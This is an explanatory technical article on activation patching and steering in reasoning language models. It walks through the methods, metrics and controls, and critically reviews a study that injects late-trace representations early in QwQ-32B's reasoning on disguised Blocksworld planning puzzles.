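# Injecting a model's internal representations into earlier positions of its reasoning: methods, measured effects and what they prove

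## Hidden states, reasoning positions and what an injection does

Before answering a hard question, a reasoning language model writes intermediate text called a chain of thought, or trace. As it writes, the model also computes long vectors of numbers that never appear in the text. Interpretability researchers want to know which of these vectors the answer depends on. One way to find out is to copy a vector from one point in a computation, insert it at an earlier point in another (an injection), and see what happens to the answer.

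The technique comes from activation patching, which overwrites some of a model's internal numbers, called activations, with ones saved from another run (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Researchers have mostly used it to find which parts of a network handle a given task, such as recalling that the Colosseum is in Rome. Applied to reasoning traces, it bears on whether the written steps help the model compute the answer or only explain it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) starts with this question.

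### What a model holds at each position

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("attack" may take two, "att" and "ack"). Each token occupies one position in the sequence. The model turns the token into a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to what came in:

$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + F_{\ell}(h^{\ell-1})$$

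Here $h^{\ell}$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for one position after layer $\ell$, and $F_{\ell}$ is what that layer computes. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, compare the running sum to a communication channel. Layers add to the sum without overwriting it, so information present at layer 10 can still be there at layer 40.

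Much of the work in a layer treats each position separately. Attention is the exception, the step through which one position takes in information from others. For position $t$ the layer computes a query vector $q_t$, and for every position $j$ a key $k_j$ and a value $u_j$. It then weights the positions by how well their keys match the query:

$$\alpha_{t \to j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + m_{tj}\right)$$

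Softmax turns the scores into non-negative weights that sum to 1, and position $t$ receives the weighted sum of the values $u_j$. Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The term $m_{tj}$ is minus infinity for every position $j$ after $t$, which gives those positions zero weight. Information therefore flows only forward along the text. Because the keys and values of a finished position never change, the model stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

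Suppose an experimenter changes the hidden state at position 1,500, after layer 20. Layers 21 and up compute from the changed vector, so the keys and values they store for position 1,500 also change. Every later token can attend to those stored vectors, and the trace may continue for another 15,000 tokens. The edit can also act through the text, because if it changes the next token, everything afterwards depends on that new token.

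The edit doesn't change the keys and values that layers 1 to 20 had already stored for position 1,500, so later positions still receive the original version from those layers. An edit after the last layer leaves the cache unchanged and can act only through the next token. Recomputing the cache can also remove an edit's effect on it. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) edited traces on a block-stacking puzzle (Blocksworld) with disguised action names, and they warn that when their software recomputes the cache, it leaves out the edit.

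### Donor, recipient and the ways to combine them

The experimenter takes an activation from one run, called the donor run, and puts it into another, called the recipient run. Patching replaces the recipient's entire activation, while steering modifies it by adding, mixing in or subtracting a vector. The donor vector can come from a single moment or be an average of one word's hidden states over many runs.

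As a two-dimensional example, suppose the recipient's hidden state is $h = (3, 4)$, with length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, and the donor vector is $v = (6, -8)$, with length 10.

| Operation | Formula | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | $h \leftarrow v$ | (6, −8) | 10 |
| Adding, with $a = 1/2$ | $h \leftarrow h + a v$ | (6, 0) | 6 |
| Subtracting, with $a = 1/2$ | $h \leftarrow h - a v$ | (0, 8) | 8 |
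| Mixing and restoring the length, with $s = 2/3$ | $h' = s h + (1 - s) v$, then $h \leftarrow h' \, \lVert h \rVert / \lVert h' \rVert$ | (4, 0), then (5, 0) | 5 |

Patching erases everything the recipient held at that position and layer, including any information about its own context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that the donor's value may be incompatible with the recipient's context. Steering keeps part of the old state. In the table, adding and mixing give vectors that point the same way and differ only in length. This is because mixing with share $s$ gives the direction of $h + \frac{1-s}{s} v$, which for $s = 2/3$ is $h$ plus half of $v$.

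A state much longer or shorter than usual can disturb the layers above for reasons unrelated to its content. To avoid this, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, rotate the recipient's state towards the donor vector without changing its length. In the example, a full rotation would give (3, −4), the same result as patching in the donor vector and then rescaling it to the recipient's length.

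The strength of an injection depends on the length of the donor vector as well as on the share $s$. With a donor vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as before, the mixing formula turns $h$ by about 6 degrees, compared with 53 degrees in the table. Vectors from which the experimenter has subtracted an average tend to be shorter than full hidden states, so the same $s$ tends to turn $h$ less.

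### Three meanings of "earlier"

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes an injection by the vector's source (a prompt, a position $i$, a layer $\ell$) and target (another prompt, a position $i^*$, a layer $\ell^*$). The notation helps because "injecting into an earlier point" can mean three different experiments.

The recipient point may be earlier in the trace. The Blocksworld study takes vectors from around token 7,000 and injects them at the same layer, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. The donor vectors reflect thousands of tokens of reasoning that the recipient has not yet generated, and the experiment tests whether supplying the product of that reasoning earlier helps.

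The recipient point may instead be the last position of the prompt, before any reasoning. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas run the same question under two prompts, one asking for step-by-step work and one asking for the answer alone. They then replace the state $z$, from which the answer-only run is about to produce its first answer token, with the state of token $i$ in the step-by-step trace (in effect, $z^{\ell} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}$). The answer-only run has no trace to attend to, so this one vector is all it receives from the step-by-step run.

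An injection can also change the layer while keeping the position the same. In back-patching, the experimenter takes a state from, say, layer 30 and inserts it at layer 10 of the same position. This lets the model apply layers 11 to 30 a second time but adds no information from later in the text. An improvement therefore suggests that the model needed more layers, not that it lacked a trace.

### What an experimenter can measure

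Accuracy is the share of recipient runs that end in the correct answer. The rate of changed answers is the share whose answer differs from the unedited run's. The stricter flip-to-donor rate counts only the edited runs whose answer changes to the correct answer for the donor run.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) shows this difference in a small model that reasons in six "latent" vectors instead of words. The study paired arithmetic problems that shared the last input but differed in an intermediate value, then swapped one hidden state between the two runs. Swapping the state at the marker that opens the latent reasoning changed 98.7% of answers, and 90.1% of all answers became the donor problem's answer. Another 9% or so changed to an answer that belonged to neither problem, which looks more like damage than a transfer of content.

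A rise in accuracy and a flip to the donor's answer are evidence of different things. An injection can raise the recipient's accuracy on its own problem in several ways. The vector may carry a better encoding of the problem. It may also only disrupt a misleading association; in the Blocksworld study, even random vectors raised accuracy when injected into early layers. If the donor and recipient work on the same question, the vector may contain the finished answer.

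A flip requires a donor with a different correct answer. The recipient can give that answer more often than chance only if something specific to the donor's problem was transferred and the rest of the computation used it. Because the donor's answer is wrong for the recipient's question, accuracy on that question can fall sharply even when the swap succeeds. A high flip rate doesn't show whether the state helps with reasoning, because copying a finished answer would also produce one. It also doesn't show that the vector held everything needed for the output, since, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the layers after the patch can add information.

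Raw accuracy is hard to compare across experiments with different starting points. Liang and Pan therefore report lift, the part of the lost accuracy that a patch restores:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{baseline}}{\text{clean} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the accuracy of runs with a corrupted input, and "clean" is the accuracy with the correct input. If corruption lowers accuracy from 80% to 20% and a patch brings it back to 50%, the patch has recovered half of the lost accuracy, so lift is 0.5. Putting a state from a successful run into a failing one tests whether the state is enough to restore the behaviour (sufficiency). Putting a state from a failing run into a successful one tests whether the behaviour breaks without the original state (necessity). Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

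All these counts register an edit only when it pushes an answer over a threshold. The log-probability of an answer, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, also picks up smaller shifts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures like this for exploratory work. They most trust the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and for a wrong one, but they add that a patch that merely damages the model can improve that difference by making the wrong answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different interpretations.

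Continuous measures, such as the answer's probability, are hard to use in long traces. The answer comes thousands of tokens after the edit, and its probability depends on everything the model wrote in between, so it is reasonable to count correct answers instead.

### Controls

A self-patch puts the recipient's own state back where it came from, so nothing should change. If something does, the cause is the code or the arithmetic, not the donor's content. This check is useful in long traces, where a rounding difference at one token can change the rest of the trace. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that the optimisations in their software introduce numerical instability over extended reasoning. The check also has to suit the operation, because mixing a state with itself returns the same state for any $s$, whereas adding half of a state to itself increases its norm.

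The random control repeats the intervention with a random vector of matched length, which rules out the explanation that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the real states in their successful patches with such vectors, 20.7% of the patches still led to the correct answer. So most, but far from all, of the successes depended on the content of the state. The control is lenient because a random direction is unlike anything the model produces, and a real hidden state might do better simply by being realistic.

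The shuffled control addresses that objection by assigning real representations to the wrong items. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, the vector for "pick up" might go to the tokens that mean "stack". If correctly matched vectors still do better, the match between vector and item matters, not just the general properties of such vectors. Kharlapenko and colleagues used shuffled vectors in their subtraction experiments because random ones were too weak a baseline.

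A wrong vector can make the model perform worse, so a gap between matched and shuffled runs may come from harm in the shuffled runs rather than help in the matched ones. Only a comparison with unedited runs can distinguish the two. Mehrafarin and Konstas use a more closely matched control, the average of the states from the same trace whose individual patches failed. This keeps the question, trace and layer fixed. But they sorted the states by whether their patches succeeded, so the sorting itself produces part of the contrast.

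### Readable and used

Researchers need injections because finding information in a hidden state does not show that the model uses it. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some quantity from hidden states, but its success shows only that the quantity is readable there. A layer can represent a concept that plays no part in the final prediction, a known limitation of probing that Van Duijn and colleagues call a causal gap. Information can remain in the running sum after the model has finished using it, and a probe will still find it. In the model that Liang and Pan studied, probes recovered the intermediate value at all six latent positions with confidence close to 1. Swapping the state at the first position flipped 80.1% of answers to the donor's, but swapping it at the fifth flipped only 0.5%, and at the sixth there was no effect. This does not quite prove that the late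 positions are unused, because each swap left the copies at the other positions in place. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to all latent positions except the sixth, the model still got 28% of its answers right, compared with 3.8% when they blocked the sixth too.

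## Late-trace representations injected early in a planning trace

Kharlapenko and colleagues used puzzles in which words don't have their normal meanings. The model has to infer what each word means from a list of rules, which takes thousands of tokens. They tested whether the model solves more puzzles when representations from late in its reasoning are injected near the start.

### Blocksworld under other names

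Blocksworld is a standard test problem in automated planning. The task is to rearrange a few blocks into given stacks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The hand that moves the blocks can hold only one at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top. Planning researchers call a statement about the state of the blocks, such as "on the table" or "clear" (nothing on top), a predicate.

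Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but uses different words. In its original version, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "X is on Y" becomes "X craves Y". The rules define the new words only through one another. For example, the model may attack an object only if "province" (the block is clear) and "planet" (it is on the table) are true of that object and "harmony" (the hand is empty) holds. Afterwards, "pain" (the hand holds the block) is true of the object. The table gives the solution to one puzzle in both vocabularies. In this puzzle, block C starts on top of A, B starts on the table, and the goal is a stack with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top.

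| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C |
| 3 | pick up A | attack A |
| 4 | stack A on C | overcome A from C |
| 5 | pick up B | attack B |
| 6 | stack B on A | overcome B from A |

The disguise comes from *PlanBench* (2022), a planning benchmark that replaces names with either misleading words or random strings. This renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but it affects language models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed only the predicates of Blocksworld and left every optimal plan unchanged. The share of valid plans from the model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules did not allow at that point, but it never refused to answer.

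Models that write long traces handle renamed planning problems better than those that don't. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1 solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of the Mystery version and 37.3% of a version with random strings, on which earlier models had scored zero. Renaming has since come to affect frontier models less. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 360 much harder tasks from eight planning domains, with and without random strings for names. With random strings, DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 157 solved tasks to 93, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 245 to 231.

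Switching to Mystery Blocksworld hurts QwQ-32B, the March 2025 model that Kharlapenko and colleagues studied, much more. It solved 96% of 300 four-block puzzles in ordinary Blocksworld and 35% in the original Mystery version, and its average trace grew from 3,633 tokens to 16,186. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model of the same size without such reasoning training, fell from 38% to zero. QwQ-32B is useful here because its weights are public, so researchers can read and edit its hidden states, and because it succeeds and fails often enough for an intervention to raise or lower its score.

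To separate the puzzle's structure from any particular choice of words, the team built 14 more vocabularies, which they call namings, for 15 in all. QwQ-32B's accuracy varied widely between them. It solved 5% of puzzles when the actions were plant, harvest, nurture and prune, 14% when they were the courtroom terms prosecute, acquit, testify and appeal, and 48% when they were whisper, banish, entangle and unmask. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that related words suggest a setting of their own, which makes it harder for the model to set aside their usual meanings.

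Five extra namings, left out of most experiments, partly fit this account. Accuracy was only 7% with a highly misleading naming in which "release" meant pick up and "grasp" meant put down. But it was also only 27% with a coherent cooking vocabulary and 29% with invented words such as "flixate" and "grample". If misleading associations explained the whole loss, invented words should have been among the easiest, but their accuracy was well below that of the best real-word namings.

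Naming 3 used random strings, so "pick up" became "tltezi". QwQ-32B still solved 65% of these puzzles, with traces of only about 2,000 tokens, because it identified the task as Blocksworld and translated the strings back, as the traces show. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro do the same with Blocksworld and three other domains. Kharlapenko and colleagues take QwQ-32B's recognition of the puzzle as a sign that some version of it was in the training data in disguised form, and they excluded this naming from the analysis of representations. On the remaining 14 namings, QwQ-32B's average accuracy without any intervention is 25%.

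### From hidden states to refined representations

The vectors that go into the injection are averages, built in three steps for each layer separately. Take the word "attack" in naming 1. The experimenters go to a chosen point in each trace, such as token 7,000, and find every mention of "attack" in the stretch of tokens just before it (100 tokens in the main text, 200 in the appendix). They average the hidden states over the tokens of each mention, including one token before the word, and then over all mentions in all traces of the batch:

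$$r_a = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{i \in s} h_i$$

Here $a$ is the action, $S$ is the set of mentions, and $s$ is the set of positions one mention occupies. A refined representation is an average of this kind from late in the trace.

Most of what $r_a$ contains has nothing to do with "attack" in particular. Every action word in the same stretch of the same traces shares the topic, the style and the distance from the start. The second step removes this common part by subtracting the mean over all actions (the procedure treats predicates the same way, as a separate group):

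$$\tilde{r}_a = r_a - \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a' \in A} r_{a'}$$

Suppose the four averages, in two dimensions, are (11, 4), (9, 4), (10, 6) and (10, 2). Subtracting their mean, (10, 4), gives the centred vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). These are much shorter than the originals, contain only what distinguishes one action from the others, and add up to zero.

These centred vectors still belong to one naming. The third step averages the vectors for the same underlying action across namings, so that "attack", "illuminate", "plant" and the other words for picking up a block all contribute to a single vector:

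$$\bar{r}_a = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{n \in N} \tilde{r}_a^{\,n}$$

Averaging over namings should largely cancel whatever is specific to the particular word, leaving its role in the puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues call the centred vectors from one naming "in-naming" representations and the averages over namings "cross-naming" representations. As the formula is written, the cross-naming vector also includes the naming it is later injected into, but with a weight of only about one in fifteen.

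### Convergence by about 7,000 tokens

If the model works out what the words stand for, its representations of "attack" in one naming and "illuminate" in another should become more similar as the traces proceed. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between matching actions in different namings rose substantially over the trace and levelled off at around 7,000 tokens, at about the point where the traces usually turn from examining single actions to chaining them into plans. In deeper layers, the vectors cluster by action rather than by vocabulary, and the clusters begin to separate at around layers 20 to 30.

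QwQ-32B's representations change in a similar way on ordinary Blocksworld, where the actions keep their usual names. Its vectors for "pick up" and the other actions start with almost no similarity to those from late in the Mystery traces, then move towards them. So the model is doing more than adjusting to unfamiliar names, since even familiar words take on a more specific meaning as it reasons about a particular puzzle.

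Similarities between different actions became more negative over the trace, and Kharlapenko and colleagues read this as the model actively telling the actions apart. Centring alone would produce much of the effect. Because the centred vectors add up to zero, a vector that resembles the average for its own action must on balance point away from the averages for the other three. With four vectors of equal length, a matched similarity of 0.6 means that the mismatched similarities average −0.2. The fall in mismatched similarity therefore adds little information beyond the rise in matched similarity.

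Convergence also occurs in models that can't reliably solve the puzzles. The experimenters fed QwQ-32B's traces to the base model it was trained from, and the base model's vectors converged similarly, though a little more slowly. Vectors also converged in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another reasoning model, which solved just 8% of the puzzles in the original Mystery naming. A model's hidden states can thus come to reflect what the words stand for because the preceding text makes it clear, even if the model can't use those states to plan. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found something similar in other tasks, where models largely failed to use representations they had formed from their context when a later task required them.

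### The injection step by step

Kharlapenko and colleagues took donor vectors from token 7,000 of the model's traces for 40 puzzles it had solved. The recipients were 100 different four-block puzzles. For each recipient, they took the first 2,500 tokens of an existing trace, found every mention of an action or predicate between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, and edited the hidden states of those mentions at one layer. The model then continued the trace on its own to an answer.

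The figure of 40 solved traces assumes the average accuracy of 20% on 200 puzzles. With the gardening words, the model's accuracy was 5%, which would yield only about ten solved traces, so the vectors for the hardest namings are probably based on fewer traces.

The edit mixes the original vector $h$ with $v$, the donor vector for the same action or predicate: $h' = s h + (1 - s) v$, with $s = 2/3$. It then rescales the result to the length of $h$.

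Because a centred vector is short, giving the donor a one-third share turns the state only slightly. Suppose, with invented lengths, that $h$ has length 100, $v$ has length 30, and the two are perpendicular. Two thirds of $h$ is 66.7 and one third of $v$ is 10, so $h'$ is (66.7, 10), with length 67.4. Rescaling to length 100 gives (98.9, 14.8). The state has turned by arctan(10/66.7), or about 8.5 degrees. If $v$ were as long as $h$, the state would have turned by 26.6 degrees.

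In the same example, the state has a component of 14.8 along $v$ after the injection, about half of the donor vector's 30. So the recipient gets roughly half of what distinguishes a late "attack" from the other actions, in addition to whatever it has already computed. A cross-naming vector turns the state even less. If 20 of the 30 units lay in a direction shared by all namings and the rest varied randomly between them, averaging 14 namings would give a vector of length 21. Injecting it would turn the state by about 6 degrees.

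The design rules out some simple explanations. The donor and recipient puzzles differ, so the vector can't contain a finished plan for the recipient puzzle. Any general signal that a trace is far along or going well should be common to all the action words, so centring should remove it. The text up to token 2,500 stays fixed, so the edit can't work by changing that text.

On the other hand, the injection gives the model only a head start, because an unedited run refines its own representations by about token 7,000, with most of the trace still ahead. Mentions after token 2,500 also receive no edit. A small gain would therefore be unsurprising even if refined representations mattered a lot.

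### The gain on single namings

The paper's overview reports a rise from 33% to as much as 43%. These figures are for naming 1, the original Mystery vocabulary, with the best of four layers. The starting figure is 33% rather than 35% because it covers only the test puzzles, not all 300. The next table gives results for all 14 namings in the same way, with gains in percentage points. Each naming was tested on about 100 puzzles, so one point is about one puzzle.

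| Naming | Words for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Unedited accuracy | Best gain, in-naming | Best gain, cross-naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% | +10 | +11 |
| 2 | illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% | +5 | +5 |
| 4 | swim, fire, deduct, respond | 25% | +3 | +3 |
| 5 | whisper, calculate, orbit, navigate | 24% | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | decode, hibernate, thunder, quench | 26% | +5 | +7 |
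| 7 | explore, ripen, weave, bloom | 19% | +2 | +3 |
| 8 | harvest, ignite, carve, suspend | 11% | +2 | +4 |
| 9 | construct, demolish, reinforce, collapse | 25% | +2 | +1 |
| 10 | plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% | +9 | +5 |
| 11 | prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% | 0 | +2 |
| 12 | broadcast, receive, encrypt, decode | 16% | +6 | +2 |
| 13 | whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% | +6 | +6 |
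| 14 | question, resolve, interweave, liberate | 24% | +2 | +2 |
| 15 | summon, dismiss, fold, unravel | 34% | +4 | +4 |

Almost every entry is positive, but most would be positive even if injection had no effect, because of how the table selects them. For each naming, it keeps the highest of four results, from layers 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the highest of four noisy numbers tends to be above zero. Based on the standard errors in the next table, the in-naming gains of individual namings at a fixed layer had a standard deviation (the typical distance from their mean) of about 3.8 points. Four independent draws with that spread and a true mean of zero would have an average maximum of about 3.9 points, which matches the in-naming column's average of 3.9.

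This comparison slightly overstates the maximum gain that chance would produce, because gains at different layers are measured against the same unedited runs and so aren't independent. Even so, it means the best-layer figures can't show on their own that the injection works. The same applies to the 10-point rise on naming 1, which is the largest of 56 in-naming results (14 namings at four layers). The largest of 56 independent draws from pure noise with this spread would average nearly 9 points.

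Kharlapenko and colleagues give a reason to look at namings individually. They suggest that different namings respond to steering at different layers, so averaging across namings at any one layer understates what steering can do. That may be right, and one could test it by choosing the best layer for each naming on one set of puzzles and measuring the gain on another.

### The gain across namings

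The averages at fixed layers do not involve this selection. For each condition, Kharlapenko and colleagues took the mean gain over the 14 namings and tested whether it exceeded zero. The standard error (SE) measures how much such a mean would typically vary by chance, and the p-value is the probability of a gain at least as large as the one observed if the true gain were zero.

| Layer | Vector | Mean gain (points) | SE | p (one-tailed) |
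|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | in-naming | 1.57 | 0.84 | 0.042 |
| 20 | cross-naming | 1.79 | 0.97 | 0.044 |
| 20 | random | −0.36 | 1.08 | 0.627 |
| 30 | in-naming | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.313 |
| 30 | cross-naming | 1.36 | 1.20 | 0.139 |
| 40 | in-naming | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.274 |
| 40 | cross-naming | 1.43 | 0.64 | 0.021 |
| 50 | in-naming | 0.36 | 1.01 | 0.365 |
| 50 | cross-naming | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.075 |

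Three of the gains, of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, are statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The largest came from injecting cross-naming vectors at layer 20, which raised the number of puzzles solved from about 351 to about 376 out of 1,400. The model solves 96% of puzzles with ordinary names, so this injection recovered around 2.5% of the accuracy lost when the names were disguised.

I would not put much weight on any single p-value in this table, and there are a few separate reasons.

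The tests are one-tailed. They test only for gains, not for harm, which halves the p-values. With two-tailed tests, the p-values would be 0.042 for the cross-naming result at layer 40 and 0.084 and 0.088 for the two results at layer 20, so only the first would stay below 0.05.

None of the results with refined vectors is significant after correcting for the number of tests. Running eight tests at the 0.05 level gives up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With eight refined-vector conditions, the threshold is 0.05/8, or about 0.006, and the lowest p-value is 0.021. The experimenters also tried layers 1, 5, 10 and 60, and counting those tests would lower the threshold further.

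Bonferroni is a strict correction, though, and is based only on the best result. Three of the eight tests passed, compared with the 0.4 expected by chance. If the tests were independent, three or more would pass by chance only 0.6% of the time. But they aren't independent, because all eight compare against the same unedited runs. If those runs happened to go badly, every gain in the table would look too large. This correlation makes multiple passes more likely, but the probability of three or more by chance still can't exceed 13% (the expected 0.4 divided by 3). All eight means are positive, which also suggests a real effect, though the shared baseline weakens this evidence too.

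The p-values leave out two sources of uncertainty. First, the t-test treats the 14 namings as independent observations, but they all use the same underlying puzzles and receive the same cross-naming vectors. The tests therefore give some evidence about how the gain might carry over to new vocabularies, but less about new puzzles. Second, the experimenters chose $s = 2/3$ after trying several values with in-naming vectors at layer 20. The paper describes one set of puzzles for extracting vectors and one for testing them, but none for tuning. If the tuning used the test puzzles, the in-naming result at layer 20 is somewhat inflated. The inflation is probably small, since 4/5 did slightly better and the experimenters preferred 2/3 for being steadier across namings.

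The experiment was also too small to detect effects of this size reliably. With a standard error near 1, a true gain of 1.5 points would miss the threshold about half the time, so the weak results at layers 30 and 50 are not evidence that injection has no effect there. The 95% confidence interval for the cross-naming gain is −0.3 to 3.9 points at layer 20 and just above 0 to 2.8 at layer 40. The table most likely reflects a small real benefit, but confirming it would take a replication with more puzzles and with the layer and strength fixed beforehand.

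A real gain in accuracy might not mean that the model produced better plans. The experimenters stopped every run at 24,576 tokens, and the average trace on naming 1 takes about 16,000, so an injection that saved the model some early exploration could let more runs finish before the limit. Comparing the lengths of edited and unedited traces, and how many of each reached the limit, would distinguish this effect from better planning.

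### Random vectors

Random vectors with the same lengths as the in-naming ones also raised accuracy at layers up to about 10. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that noise in the early layers blurs the ordinary meaning of a word like "harvest" and so removes a distraction, which fits the poor accuracy on coherent vocabularies. Because random vectors help in these layers, a gain from refined vectors there is weak evidence about their content.

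At layer 20, noise no longer helped, with a mean change of −0.36 points. The refined vectors still produced gains of 1.57 and 1.79 points, as one would expect if their content mattered. These gains were significant and the change under noise was not, but the tests compared each condition with zero and did not test the difference between conditions. The refined vectors outperformed noise by 1.9 and 2.2 points. If the conditions varied independently, these differences would be about 1.4 and 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance. A paired comparison on the same puzzles might be more precise.

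Cross-naming vectors are averages, so they are probably shorter than in-naming vectors, whose length the random control vectors match. If so, the random edit turned the state at least as far as the cross-naming edit did, and a stronger edit can't explain why the cross-naming vectors did better.

### Shuffled vectors

Kharlapenko and colleagues also ran a shuffled control on fewer namings and layers. They swapped the in-naming vectors so that every mention of a given word received the same wrong vector, and kept the window, strength and rescaling the same.

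The effect of shuffled vectors depended on the layer. They raised accuracy up to about layer 5, as random vectors had, but lowered it between roughly layers 5 and 20. From layer 30 on, they raised it again, by about as much as correctly matched vectors did.

Results from the middle layers support the idea that the match between vector and word matters. The wrong vector does harm in these layers, and the right one seems to help at layer 20, the upper end of the range. Both effects are needed to support the idea, and layer 20 is the only layer where the study shows both alongside a random control that has no benefit.

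The later-layer results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. If a vector helped by giving the model the correct meaning of "attack" (picking up a block), then a vector for the wrong meaning (stacking) should hurt. Kharlapenko and colleagues propose that the action vectors share structural components, so even a mismatched vector can sometimes help if it resembles the model's real states. They present the control as exploratory, note that the late-layer effects varied between namings, and say they can't yet explain the gains around layer 30.

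Under their proposal, the gain from layer 30 on does not depend on the specific meaning of the action. The proposal needs some qualification, because centring has already removed the vectors' mean. After a consistent swap, the vectors still lie along the directions in which the model distinguishes actions, and each word still has its own vector, the same at every mention. This may help the model keep the four words apart. Alternatively, the model may have mostly finished using an action's identity by layer 30. Later tokens could then still get the correct meaning from the unedited lower layers, and a wrong label higher up would do little damage.

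The lowest p-value in the table is for the cross-naming gain of 1.43 points at layer 40, in the range where shuffled in-naming vectors did about as well as matched ones. Nobody ran the shuffled control with cross-naming vectors, so this gain may still depend on the correct match, but the available control gives no reason to think so. The evidence for content-specific help therefore comes mainly from layer 20, where the two gains have p-values of 0.042 and 0.044. When Kharlapenko and colleagues later replaced the representations outright and subtracted them, they measured the effect against shuffled vectors from the start.

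## Replacing and subtracting the refined representations

The injection experiment left most of the recipient's own state in place. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried two harsher edits on QwQ-32B. One replaced the states of action and predicate words entirely, and the other subtracted the refined vectors from those states. Both edits covered tokens 2,000 to 4,000 of the trace and a range of layers, whereas each injection changed a single layer.

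### Symbolic patching

If the refined vectors capture what an action does in the puzzle, whatever its name, the model should be able to work with them in place of its own states. Symbolic patching tests this by giving each action $a$ the vector

$$r_a^{\text{sym}} = m + c\,\bar{r}_a$$

Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the action's cross-naming vector, $m$ is the mean over all actions (predicates have their own mean), and $c$ is a scale factor (the experimenters tried 10 and 20). The paper describes $m$ as the mean of the cross-naming vectors, but those sum to zero, so $m$ is presumably the mean before centring. The patch replaces the state at each mention of the action with the resulting vector, in all layers up to a chosen end layer. Every "attack" in the window then has the same state in those layers, which erases anything the original states held about a particular mention, such as the block involved.

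The scale factors are surprisingly large, given that Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted the symbolic vectors to stay close to states the model normally produces. A factor of 1 would do that. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the mean is (10, 4) and one action's centred vector is (1, 0). A factor of 1 gives (11, 4), that action's ordinary average, while a factor of 10 gives (20, 4), ten times as far from the mean. Averaging over namings shortens the vectors, but probably by much less than tenfold. Unless the code also rescales the result, the patched states exaggerate the differences between actions far beyond those in a normal run.

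For the control, the experimenters randomly permuted the symbolic vectors. Matched vectors consistently gave higher accuracy than shuffled ones at both scales. If the patched states had no effect, both arrangements would give the same accuracy, so the later computation must depend on which vector is at which word. The control may be too mild, because a random permutation leaves one item in its original place on average, and some swaps change less than others. The vectors for "stack" and "unstack", for example, are closer to each other than to those for the other two actions.

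Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that the model can operate on vectors that don't depend on the naming. That independence needs a stricter test, because about a fifteenth of each cross-naming vector comes from the recipient's own naming. Multiplying the whole vector by 10 or 20 brings this part back to roughly its natural size. Leaving the recipient's naming out of the averages would remove the doubt.

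### One vector for every action

The experimenters didn't simply compare patched runs with unedited ones because the model kept what they call reasonable accuracy even when they replaced all the actions with a single vector. That replacement removes everything that distinguishes "attack" from "feast" in the patched states. They give no figure, and for a model that solves 25% of the puzzles unedited, "reasonable" could include a substantial loss. Still, the model can evidently solve at least some of the puzzles without distinct states for the action words in this part of the trace.

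The model could get the same information from several other places. The rules in the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of the trace contain unedited mentions of every action. The words around a patched mention can also help identify the action. In the original Mystery naming, "feast" and "overcome" take two blocks and the word "from", while "attack" and "succumb" take one block. A valid plan also alternates between actions that fill the hand and actions that empty it. So in a written plan, the number of blocks and the place in the sequence are enough to identify each action, even with its name blanked out. After the window, the model also has about 12,000 tokens left, on average, in which to work out the actions again.

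This makes a comparison with unedited runs hard to interpret. The paper's abstract reports that symbolic representations can replace many of the model's own "with minimal performance loss". But if a vector with no information about the action also leaves accuracy reasonable, a small loss is weak evidence that the symbolic vectors served the same function as the originals. A large loss would also be ambiguous, because overwriting many layers with unnatural states could break the computation whatever the vectors encode. Shuffling keeps the same vectors and positions, so this general damage should roughly cancel when shuffled and unshuffled runs are compared.

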